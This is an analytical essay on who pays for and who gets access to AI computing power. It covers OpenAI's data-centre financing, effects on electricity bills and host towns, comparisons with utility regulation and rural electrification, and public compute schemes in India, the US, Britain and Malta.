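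The two remarks are easier to reconcile if the first is about the next decade and the second about a particular year. Data centres take years to plan, and a company that orders chips today has to guess what customers will want in 2028. So builders can overshoot demand for a year or two even if it grows enormously over the long run.

A glut could affect poorer users in very different ways. If models become extremely efficient, it would be the abundance Altman promised. But if costs stay high, data centres may sit idle for lack of paying customers while many people still can't afford the AI they run.

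On 16 November Altman warned about another kind of surplus. He said there are now many chipmakers, and many are "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips", but OpenAI's demand and data centres are limited. In the fuller version of his remarks in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), he explains that the industry used to have essentially one supplier, which could ask a few AI companies what they needed and plan accordingly. With several suppliers, each may count the same order. If three chipmakers each prepare 10 gigawatts of chips for OpenAI and it buys 10 in total, they have 20 left to sell elsewhere.

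Altman added that underlying demand was solid, and Duprey reports that he still expected it to grow in the long run. OpenAI also benefits when its suppliers believe this warning, because a chipmaker that doubts it can sell everything to OpenAI has reason to offer a lower price.

The suppliers' order books still looked full. The memory maker Micron had customers for more than 75% of the next financial year's shipments and couldn't say when supply would catch up with demand. AMD also said demand exceeded supply. But these order books aren't independent evidence against Altman's warning, because the suppliers may be relying on the same few customers. Nvidia's shares had fallen 29% in a month by then, so investors were evidently worried.

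Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, had already described a more cautious policy than flooding the market. "The objective is not to build the most infrastructure," she wrote in July on OpenAI's website, but to have the right capacity at the right time "against credible demand". OpenAI judges that demand from its users, business contracts, revenue and how busy its machines are. It uses technical and commercial milestones to decide when projects go ahead.

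Friar's approach of matching supply to credible demand makes sense for a company that could otherwise go bankrupt, but it is hard to reconcile with "flood the market". Flooding the market means building capacity before there are customers for it at current prices, so that prices have to fall. Friar's approach may also favour customers with money, since a signed contract from a bank is stronger evidence of future demand than millions of people who would use more AI if it were free. Friar does count growth in users, including free ones, which makes this less of a concern.

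### Would OpenAI let its own prices collapse?

Companies usually stop expanding when more output would lower their profits. Demirer and colleagues found that the short-run price elasticity of demand is slightly above 1. At that level, a price cut leaves OpenAI's revenue roughly unchanged, so it raises profit only if the cost of each token has also fallen.

MBI Deep Dives cites Illumina, which makes machines that read DNA, as a cautionary example in *Sam Altman's Explanation*. Many people expected cheaper sequencing to bring in far more business, but the company's revenue will be about the same in 2026 as in 2021. Cheaper AI could likewise be good for users without making its sellers any richer.

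Judging by its own forecasts, OpenAI expects to sell its much larger capacity in 2030 for about as much per gigawatt as it does now. In 2025, it had 1.9 gigawatts and just over $20 billion of annualised revenue, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. The July presentation forecasts $350 billion of revenue in 2030, which would be about $12 billion per gigawatt with the forecast capacity of 30 gigawatts. The comparison is approximate because the revenue and capacity forecasts come from different documents.

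That still allows tokens to become much cheaper. If each gigawatt produces ten times as many tokens, OpenAI can cut the price of a token by 90% and earn the same from each gigawatt. The forecasts leave out a market with so much spare capacity that OpenAI has to sell it for whatever it can get.

Competition could flood the market even if no company wanted that. Anthropic has signed deals for at least 14.8 gigawatts since October 2025, Parekh reports, and Google and the Chinese companies are building too. Each may expect to win the same customers. Idle chips earn nothing, so the owner of a finished data centre gains from selling time on them at any price above the cost of running them. OpenAI will have the same incentive, because under its long leases it will owe rent on finished buildings whether or not they are busy.

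A glut of computing power is therefore more likely to come from rivalry and mistaken forecasts than from one company's generosity. Start-ups and universities would benefit from cheap chips that AI companies had ordered but didn't need. Low prices might not last, since builders who lost money would cancel their next projects, and growing demand could bring the shortage back a few years later.

### Who loses if the forecasts are wrong

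OpenAI can't pay for all this from its own sales. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). In July, it forecast that it would pay out $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. That gap is $27 billion smaller than in its May forecast, even though its planned spending rose. Stan attributes the drop to partners financing much of the construction.

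In Ohio, for example, OpenAI starts paying rent only when SB Energy hands over finished capacity. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and supporting its credit for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to cover a shortfall of up to $105 billion if OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy can't find another tenant and has to sell. Nvidia supplies all the chips, so it is in effect helping a customer buy its products and taking on much of the risk that the customer can't pay.

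These guarantees are only as reliable as Nvidia. *'Heroes have flaws'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in mid-November, while Huang was out of his job, Altman said people still trusted the guarantees. He had little choice but to say so, since his largest project depends on that trust. Duprey reports that Nvidia expects AI companies backed by its balance sheet to provide about a quarter of its business next year.

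The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that borrowing to build AI was adding to risks in the financial system. When companies are each other's investors, suppliers and customers, financial trouble at one can quickly spread to the others.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic US senator, had raised a similar concern in January. In a letter to Altman, she said she feared that OpenAI was preparing to ask the government to guarantee its debts. Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed to the company's heavy losses and its reliance on "complex and often circular partnerships".

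Altman wrote in November 2025 that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions, and that if OpenAI failed, "other companies will continue on doing good work". That is reasonable if only OpenAI fails, because its data centres would still exist and whoever bought them cheaply could afford to charge less for AI. But it doesn't address the Bank of England's concern. If the lenders fail too, people who never used ChatGPT could lose their jobs or savings, and a government might step in to protect them whatever Altman had said.

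### Electricity bills

Data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to a government-backed projection in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Households can pay for this growth in two ways.

The first is through the cost of new equipment. A utility that builds a power line normally recovers the money from its customers over many years. If it shares the cost among all of them, households help pay for a line that a data centre needs. If four million households split the cost of Ohio's $4.2 billion of lines equally, each would owe $1,050 before interest. If the developer cancels after the utility has started building, the remaining customers may have to pay for equipment nobody uses.

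OpenAI has repeatedly promised to prevent this. In January it said it would pay its own way on energy at every Stargate site, and it gave three examples. In Wisconsin, its partners are paying for all the power infrastructure through a special electricity rate, which was still a proposal at the time. In Michigan, the utility will supply the campus from existing power plants, and the project will pay for new batteries. In Texas, SB Energy plans to pay for new generation and storage to meet most of the power needs of a campus in Milam County. SB Energy will also pay for all the lines and grid upgrades that the campus in Ohio requires.

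These are serious commitments, and they rightly put the direct costs on the data centre projects. Michigan's is the weakest, because the power its data centre takes from existing plants is no longer available to anyone else. The Texas commitment covers only "most" of the electricity, so the rest must come from elsewhere. OpenAI is also describing what it intends the arrangements to do, and it will take several years of electricity bills to find out whether they work.

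In November OpenAI added financial assurances to protect other customers if a project is late or cancelled, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). It also promised to use less power when the grid is under strain, which could save a utility from building plants that would run only a few hours a year.

But the November pledge to cover power costs applies to future American campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026). SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus, OpenAI's largest project, so the pledge wouldn't cover it, and it depends on a separate promise. OpenAI has proposed laws that would make all developers pay their electricity costs. Such laws would be more reliable than company pledges because they would also bind owners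 who had promised nothing.

The second way is through the market price of electricity, which paying for a power line does not address. When a large new buyer competes for a limited supply of power, gas or turbines, everyone may pay more. Ramesh reports that a bipartisan group of governors and the White House have pressed grid operators to add capacity faster and slow the rise in prices, partly by getting technology companies to fund power plants. New plants help, but if the data centres open first, households pay higher prices while they wait for the plants.

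OpenAI (2025) argues in its plan for American infrastructure that modernising the grid would lower costs for households. This is possible because a large customer can pay part of the existing grid's fixed costs. If a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and a data centre pays $100 million of that without adding to it, other customers' bills fall. Their bills rise if serving the data centre adds more than $100 million a year.

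This matters for Altman's argument because higher electricity bills fall hardest on poorer households, the people he says he wants to help. A household whose bill rises by $10 a month is paying half the price of a $20 ChatGPT plan, even if nobody there uses AI. If building data centres lowers the price of AI but raises the price of electricity, people who need heating more than AI may be worse off.

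### Towns and voters

By March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area, according to a Gallup survey on AIAIAI.FYI's map. The share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in the summer, according to Pew Research Center surveys.

OpenAI answers that host communities will share the benefits. In Ohio, it promises a cooling system that reuses its water and $40 million for local priorities, on top of $40 million from SB Energy. It expects the project to create 2,500 permanent jobs and generate hundreds of millions of dollars in taxes over its lifetime. It will also give up to 844,000 Ohio students $100 each in credits for Codex. The credits resemble a small version of the "compute budget" Altman once suggested for everyone on Earth, but they cover only one tool and one academic year.

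A rural county may well think this is a good deal, especially on an old industrial site. But 2,500 jobs is not many for a project this size, and the $84 million in student credits is about 0.02% of what 8 gigawatts would cost at Citi's rate. Residents also have to put up with the construction and the power lines, while most of the AI's users live elsewhere.

Secrecy has made things worse. Some developers ask local officials to sign agreements that keep construction plans from residents. In November, OpenAI promised to stop using these agreements, except for narrow protections for security and trade secrets, and to publish plans and noise projections before building starts.

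The promise came two days after Democrats won both houses of Congress on a campaign that supported limits on data-centre construction. Voters also approved dozens of local measures against such projects. In Texas, where OpenAI has three sites, including its first, governor-elect Gina Hinojosa said during her campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until the state had new safeguards. The state had only just resumed issuing gas permits after a two-month pause.

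Within days of the elections, OpenAI was discussing whether to revise how much capacity it expects to have in 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). In March, Altman had presented building more data centres as the alternative to letting society decide how to use scarce computing power. Society also decides whether to allow data centres, and a town that votes against one may be protecting its own electricity bills while making AI more expensive for people elsewhere.

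## Electricity rules and public computing schemes as other ways to share AI

Altman compares AI to electricity and water, which almost every country regulates closely, so the comparison fits poorly with his dismissal of central planning. Governments have also begun to share out computing power by rule, so readers can check his view of planning against real schemes.

### What a regulated utility has to do

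An electricity company usually has a monopoly on the wires in its area, since a second set of poles and cables would cost a great deal and bring customers nothing new. To stop the company from exploiting its position, a regulator controls what it charges. In most American states, a public commission lets a utility collect

running costs + depreciation + (rate of return × capital invested)

If a utility has $1 billion of equipment, a permitted return of 9%, running costs of $200 million a year and depreciation of $40 million, it may collect $330 million a year, an average of $660 from each of 500,000 customers. This limit protects customers from monopoly prices, but it also gives the company a reason to build too much, because its profit grows with the capital it invests.

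An electric utility must serve anyone in its area who pays the published rate. Many states also limit disconnections in winter, and poor households can often get a discount or public help with their bills.

Under these rules, regulators control the price of electricity and customers choose how to use it. A household pays the same rate to run a dialysis machine as to heat an aquarium. Altman complained about society choosing "this and not that", but electricity regulators make such choices mainly in emergencies, when they may keep a hospital's lights on and cut off a suburb.

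### How American farms got electricity

Central power stations began selling electricity in the United States in 1882. Supply grew over the following decades, but by 1935 only 10.9% of farms had electricity. Many private companies thought it unprofitable to reach remote areas, according to EBSCO's *Rural Electrification Administration*. A mile of line in the country might pass only a few customers, compared with hundreds in a city.

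The Rural Electrification Administration, a federal agency created in 1935, lent money to co-operatives that farmers formed to build their own power lines. In Douglas County, Minnesota, farmers joined one for $2.50 a share. The co-operative borrowed $50,000 at 2% interest in July 1936 to build 56 miles of line, and the first 45 farms had power in September 1937, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota*.

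That loan works out to about $890 a mile. Private companies had suggested $1,500 to $2,000, but by 1939 the agency's borrowers were building for under $825 on average, according to Living New Deal's *Rural Electrification Administration (REA) (1935)*. Cheap credit also helped. In 1944 Congress set the loan terms at 2% interest over 35 years. If three farms shared a mile of line that cost $825, each would owe about $11 a year on those terms. If the line cost $1,750 and they had to repay an ordinary loan at 6% over ten years, each would owe about $79 a year.

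By 1960 almost 97% of farms had electricity. The loans weren't responsible for all of that, since the agency's borrowers served only slightly more than half of the electrified farms in the 1960s. Private companies reached many of the others, perhaps partly to get there before a co-operative did.

The supply of materials such as poles and wire also limited what loans could achieve. A shortage stopped rural line-building during the Second World War, and the Northwest Power and Conservation Council reports that more than two million customers were connected in the five years after the war.

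The comparison with AI is imperfect because a farm ten miles from town was expensive to connect, while a ChatGPT user in a remote village with internet access costs OpenAI no more to serve than one in a city. AI companies have the least reason to serve people who can't pay for tokens and don't interest advertisers. The comparison fits better for people without a phone or an internet connection. Kitchens and Fishback (2013) explain in *Flip the Switch* that the agency's loans also helped farmers wire their houses, because they couldn't use the electricity without wiring.

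### "Too cheap to meter"

The phrase Altman borrowed dates from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he predicted much longer lives and an end to famine.

Defenders of nuclear power have argued that Strauss meant fusion, which was still a secret research programme, not the fission that powers today's reactors. Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found no evidence for this in Strauss's papers. Days after the speech, reporters asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning fission reactors. He repeated the prediction and compared electricity to water, which he said was already too cheap to meter. When he revealed the fusion programme a year later, he described fusion power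 as a very distant prospect.

The power industry disliked the slogan. The president of one utility called it a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The trade magazine Electrical World called it a delusion and wrote that utilities would welcome many more customers, "with a meter in each and every one". Utilities still meter household electricity, although nuclear plants eventually supplied almost a fifth of American power.

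The utility president's objection also applies to AI. If fuel is $20 of a $100 electricity bill, free fuel still leaves $80 to pay for power stations and wires. Most of the cost of AI is in chips and buildings, which somebody has to pay for even if electricity is free. But a seller can stop metering a product without making it free, by charging everyone a flat fee. AI companies did that for ordinary chat, though agents have made flat fees harder to offer.

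### Where AI differs from electricity

A household normally has only one set of electric wires, but it can switch from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini in a minute. That weakens the usual case for controlling prices, though less so when every seller is short of chips. A regulator would also struggle to define the product, because a token from a small model is very different from a token from a large one, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same whoever supplies it.

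AI prices also change faster than a utility commission could respond. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% about three weeks after launch, whereas a utility's request for new rates often takes most of a year. A price cap set at Luna's launch would soon have been irrelevant. On the most expensive models, a cap low enough to matter could discourage companies from building the computing capacity that would relieve a shortage.

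A duty to serve would be more useful but would cost money. GitHub turned away new Copilot subscribers for about two months in 2026, which an electricity company could not lawfully do to households in its area. If GitHub had been required to accept them without more chips, service might have slowed down for everybody. Utilities can meet their duty because they keep spare capacity and regulators let them charge customers for it. The same duty for AI would require some of the overbuilding Altman wants, and customers or taxpayers would pay for it.

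Telephone rules may be a better model. American phone companies pay into a fund that lowers phone and internet bills for people on low incomes. A similar levy on AI companies could pay for a basic allowance of AI use for people who need one, without regulators having to set the price of every model.

### India: idle GPUs and a queue for GPUs

India has one of the largest public schemes for sharing compute. In March 2024 its government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹103.7 billion, or over $1 billion. It has since signed up private cloud companies with more than 38,000 GPUs. The government subsidises approved users who rent these chips, most of which it doesn't own.

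Start-ups, small firms, universities, students and public bodies can apply. The advertised price is about ₹65 an hour, well under a dollar, but that is misleading for the best chips. The independent site veda.ng lists official bid prices for an H100 of ₹134 an hour when rented by the month and ₹153 on demand. A consultant quoted by Singh (2026), in *India's AI compute race*, says vouchers typically cover 40% to 60% of the cost. If vouchers apply to the monthly rate, the user pays ₹54 to ₹80 an hour, between a fifth and a third of the $2.74 that specialist cloud companies were charging in October.

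Government entities have received the most awards. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) reports that they had 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, while start-ups and small firms had 46. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) puts the total by August at 237 projects with 9.3 million GPU-hours. All the scheme's GPUs together could supply that many hours in about ten days.

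The total probably leaves out the largest awards. Sarvam, a start-up building Indian-language models, reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months, or about 18 million GPU-hours. Its subsidy was ₹987 million. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* put all the scheme's GPU subsidies at the time at about ₹1.12 billion. If that figure includes Sarvam's subsidy, Sarvam received 88% of the money.

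According to a letter that the Economic Times reported and veda.ng cites, providers had committed 33,099 GPUs to the IndiaAI scheme, the scheme had assigned 12,638 to users, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) attributes the low use to slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money.

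Yet Indian companies were also waiting for chips. The payments company Juspay had been told to wait three to six months for GPUs, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported in October. Two weeks earlier, a senior official had told the same newspaper there was "not enough uptake" of the scheme's GPUs. The government was likely to let providers sell the unused GPU time abroad at commercial rates, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

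The scheme's terms help explain how both could be true. The consultant told Singh that leases last no more than seven days, which is risky for a company whose work may take longer. Many of the GPUs are also better suited to running models than to training the largest ones. Start-ups with investors often get free credits from commercial clouds in their first year, so a discount that requires paperwork may not attract them. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, mentioned past breakdowns at a public supercomputer and warned that a first-come, first-served system favours institutions that are good at writing proposals.

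For its next 10,000 GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of time in advance and give it to applicants as they come forward. Guaranteeing the provider a customer could make new chips easier to finance, but it also moves the risk to taxpayers. At the scheme's average bid price of ₹115 an hour, the purchase would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half the Mission's whole budget. If users took up only 22% of the time, the state would have spent ₹39 billion on unused time.

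### The American and British schemes

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers free access to computers, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version. The money pays for co-ordination and support. Federal agencies, universities and the scheme's private partners (more than 25, by NSF's count) supply much of the computing power.

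Waiting times are reasonable. For requests received by the 15th of a month, the pilot made decisions by the end of that month, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. An applicant might wait two weeks, or a little over six if they just missed the deadline. Full requests need a three-page proposal, while small start-up requests need only a short description and are answered within two weeks, according to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025).

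The scheme's main weakness is its size. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated the early pilot's capacity at roughly 5,000 H100 chips. All the computing power it had allocated was probably enough to train GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, once, but not enough to train GPT-4. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 could have run more than a million H100s. If a good proposal needs more computing power than its chosen machine can provide, the scheme moves it to another that can meet the need "to the extent possible", according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

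A researcher also has to know that the scheme exists and how to use it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) asks whether the scheme will reach institutions with fewer resources. Awards in all 50 states are encouraging, but they could still go mostly to each state's best-equipped university.

Unlike India's scheme, Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) relies on public machines. Isambard-AI in Bristol has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn in Cambridge has 1,024 from Intel. According to the OECD, the government has committed over £350 million to them by 2030, and their uses include health care and clean energy.

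Winners receive GPU-hours instead of money. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes. Researchers in universities, companies and other organisations can ask for up to 10,000 hours over three months, and small and medium-sized firms for up to 20,000. Larger projects in favoured fields of science can ask for 50,000 to 1.4 million. A small firm's 20,000 hours would run nine GPUs continuously for three months, and renting the same time would cost about $55,000 at October's price. That is useful for testing a product but far less than the 64 GPUs a start-up might want for a year.

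The call for larger projects offers up to 8 million hours on Isambard-AI, according to the government's *AI Open Access call*. That is about a sixth of what the machine could supply in a year, enough for only five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum.

Ben-Joseph's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR Supercomputers* reproduces official terms under which small firms should get access within two weeks. Access to other British research computers is slower. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven organisations and concluded that manual expert review limits the system more than hardware does. At two services, applicants wait months, and operators described reviews that took 60 to 100 hours of staff time.

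They also found that operators usually charge a project for the hours it reserves, whether or not the machine does useful work. This rewards researchers for asking for too much. Nobody could say how much time was wasted, because British operators did not record it consistently. Seven organisations are a small sample, but bodies with different interests made some of the same complaints.

| | India | United States | Britain |
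|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over 38,000 GPUs signed up, 7,418 in use by one count | About 5,000 H100 equivalents in the early pilot | 5,448 Nvidia and 1,024 Intel chips |
| Price to users | Advertised at ₹65 an hour, more for top chips | Free | Awarded as GPU-hours |
| Who qualifies | Start-ups, small firms, researchers, students, public bodies | Researchers and educators | Researchers and firms, with larger awards for favoured sciences |
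| Who received it | 237 projects by August 2026 | About 900 teams and educators | Projects in health care and clean energy, among others |
| Wait | Slow, according to Telecom Live | Two to about six weeks | Two weeks for small firms |
| Main fault | Idle chips | Too little capacity for the largest models | Few large awards |

### An allowance for every person

These schemes serve organisations and researchers, but in *Three Observations* Altman suggested a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. He raised the idea because AI might upset the balance of power between capital and labour, and he thought this could need early action.

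The cost depends almost entirely on how large the budget is. Ten short questions a day to GPT-5.6 Luna cost 48 cents a month at list price. For 8.3 billion people, that is $48 billion a year, slightly less than Citi's estimate for building one gigawatt of capacity. A $20 monthly plan for everyone would cost $2 trillion a year, not far below the $2.6 trillion a year needed to build a gigawatt a week. Rich countries acting together could therefore afford a basic allowance, but a large one would need much of the construction Altman is asking for.

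OpenAI has since called access to AI a right. Its head of policy argued for this in August 2025, in Semafor's *To get AI right, it should be a right*, and the company did so again on 6 April 2026 in a 13-page policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. In a section on the "Right to AI", OpenAI asks policymakers to treat access to AI as they treated access to electricity and the internet, and even to subsidise it, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*.

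This differs sharply from Altman's remark about central planning a month earlier. The paper also proposes a public wealth fund, quicker welfare payments and faster construction of the electricity grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI presents all the proposals as a starting point for discussion. It has offered people who develop them research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for its models (OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026)).

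Critics quoted by Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Tech Policy Press objects that the public would pay while OpenAI profited, and notes that the company lobbied against a Californian bill that included CalCompute, a public computing cluster. OpenAI may have opposed the bill for its other provisions. Still, subsidised subscriptions would bring the company customers, whereas a public cluster would give some of those customers an alternative. Subsidised chatbot subscriptions would also leave users owning nothing, unlike the rural electricity loans, which went to farmers' co-operatives that owned the lines they built.

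Malta has already tried the subscription approach. Quartz (2026) reports that under a deal announced in May 2026, residents and citizens abroad can get a year of ChatGPT Plus if they have an account with the country's online identity system and complete a free AI course from the University of Malta. About 574,000 people are eligible, so the subscriptions would cost $138 million at the American price if everyone took one, though a government buying in bulk would presumably pay much less.

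The course could help people who have heard little about chatbots, which is a common reason for not using them. But somebody who struggles with online forms may give up before the end, and those who finish may lose the plan after a year. The offer also has no income limit, so a banker who already pays for Plus can take it.

Other countries have made narrower deals. According to a list in the Miami Herald, Estonia gave secondary school pupils and teachers an education version of ChatGPT, and Britain bought ChatGPT for 2,500 staff at its Ministry of Justice. The list also includes free ChatGPT Plus for every citizen of the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati claim is hard to reconcile with The Next Web's *Malta just became the first country to give every citizen free ChatGPT* (2026), so it needs better evidence.

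### Cash or compute

For a poor household that already has free ChatGPT, cash is usually a better gift than a ChatGPT Plus subscription. A year of Plus costs $240 in the United States. Someone who would pay only $60 for it would be much better off with the $240, which they could spend on rent or a better phone. Cash also lets people choose another company's model or wait for a cheaper one.

Giving compute makes more sense than giving money when the money can't buy compute. In early 2026, half the providers SemiAnalysis asked had no H100s left for a small customer. A bigger grant would have let a university bid against other small customers for the same few chips, and some of the money would have gone to the chips' owners in higher rents. A government that already has a machine can give the university time on it. Public research is also a good use for grants of computing time, because other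 people benefit from the results and a laboratory can't charge them all.

A voucher that people could spend with any AI company falls between the two. It would limit the money to AI, as a government might want, without choosing a supplier for everyone. If people could sell their vouchers, as with the tradable ration that Sah studied, the vouchers would be nearly the same as cash.

### Favouritism and waste

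Public schemes can favour companies with good connections or a persuasive pitch. India may take a stake of 1% to 2% in Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the article's $1.5 billion valuation, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, more than the subsidy of about $11 million. Taxpayers would share in any success, but the government would also have a financial reason to keep favouring Sarvam over its rivals.

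In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service for running other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. People asked whether a firm that had used preferential access to public GPUs should then build a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, accept that the question is fair but blame a policy that picks champions without building an industry around them. By contrast, a partner at the consultancy EY told Singh that India should concentrate its GPUs among a few deserving players, because scale matters so much for frontier models. That may well be right for training a large model, but it would do little to widen access.

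Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that subsidising compute is wasteful because it gets cheaper by itself, and that India should spend the money on data in its own languages. The price of a given quality of AI has fallen fast. But the price of renting an H100 chip rose in 2026, so a researcher who needed one that year could not count on the price falling. The case for funding data is stronger, since few foreign companies have much reason to pay for good text in India's smaller languages.

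Businesses, like governments, can end up with idle chips because they reserve capacity before they know how much they will use. Public spending on research computers can also bring large returns. Zachariadis and colleagues cite an evaluation that puts the benefits of a British programme at 6.5 to 19.5 times its cost, though such a wide range gives confidence only that the benefits exceeded the cost.

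The clearest fault of the national subscription deals is that they depend on one supplier. Once schools have built their lessons around ChatGPT, a government will find it hard to refuse a higher price. India has spread its risk more widely by using chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google. The American scheme has many partners, but they include OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. Companies that lend capacity can also reduce it when they need it themselves.

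### Whether sharing schemes compete with building

A public scheme that only reserves existing machines takes chips from other users. While chip factories are full, a government that orders new machines may also delay other buyers' orders. But the amounts are small. The American pilot and both British machines together have the equivalent of perhaps 11,000 high-end chips, while OpenAI's computing power grew by over a gigawatt in 2025.

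Several of the schemes also pay for new capacity. Britain has committed £1 billion to expand its public compute twenty-fold in five years, according to the government's *AIRR compute opportunity*. India's plan to buy five years of GPU time would give providers the kind of purchase commitment that AI companies use to get data centres financed. The REA similarly lent farmers money for power lines that private companies would not build. In each case the government adds capacity and directs some of it to people the market would serve last.

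Subscription deals do less to increase the supply of computing power. They may give OpenAI more revenue to build with, but until new chips arrive, they add users to the same machines.

The record does not support Altman's "almost always". Rural electrification worked, and the American and British computing schemes give small users an answer within weeks. India's scheme has gone badly enough that his warning deserves attention, but its trouble came mostly from short leases, slow approvals and chips that didn't suit the work. A rule that set aside a modest share of new capacity for universities and poor users, with leases as long as their projects, would avoid much of that trouble without changing the rest of the building programme.
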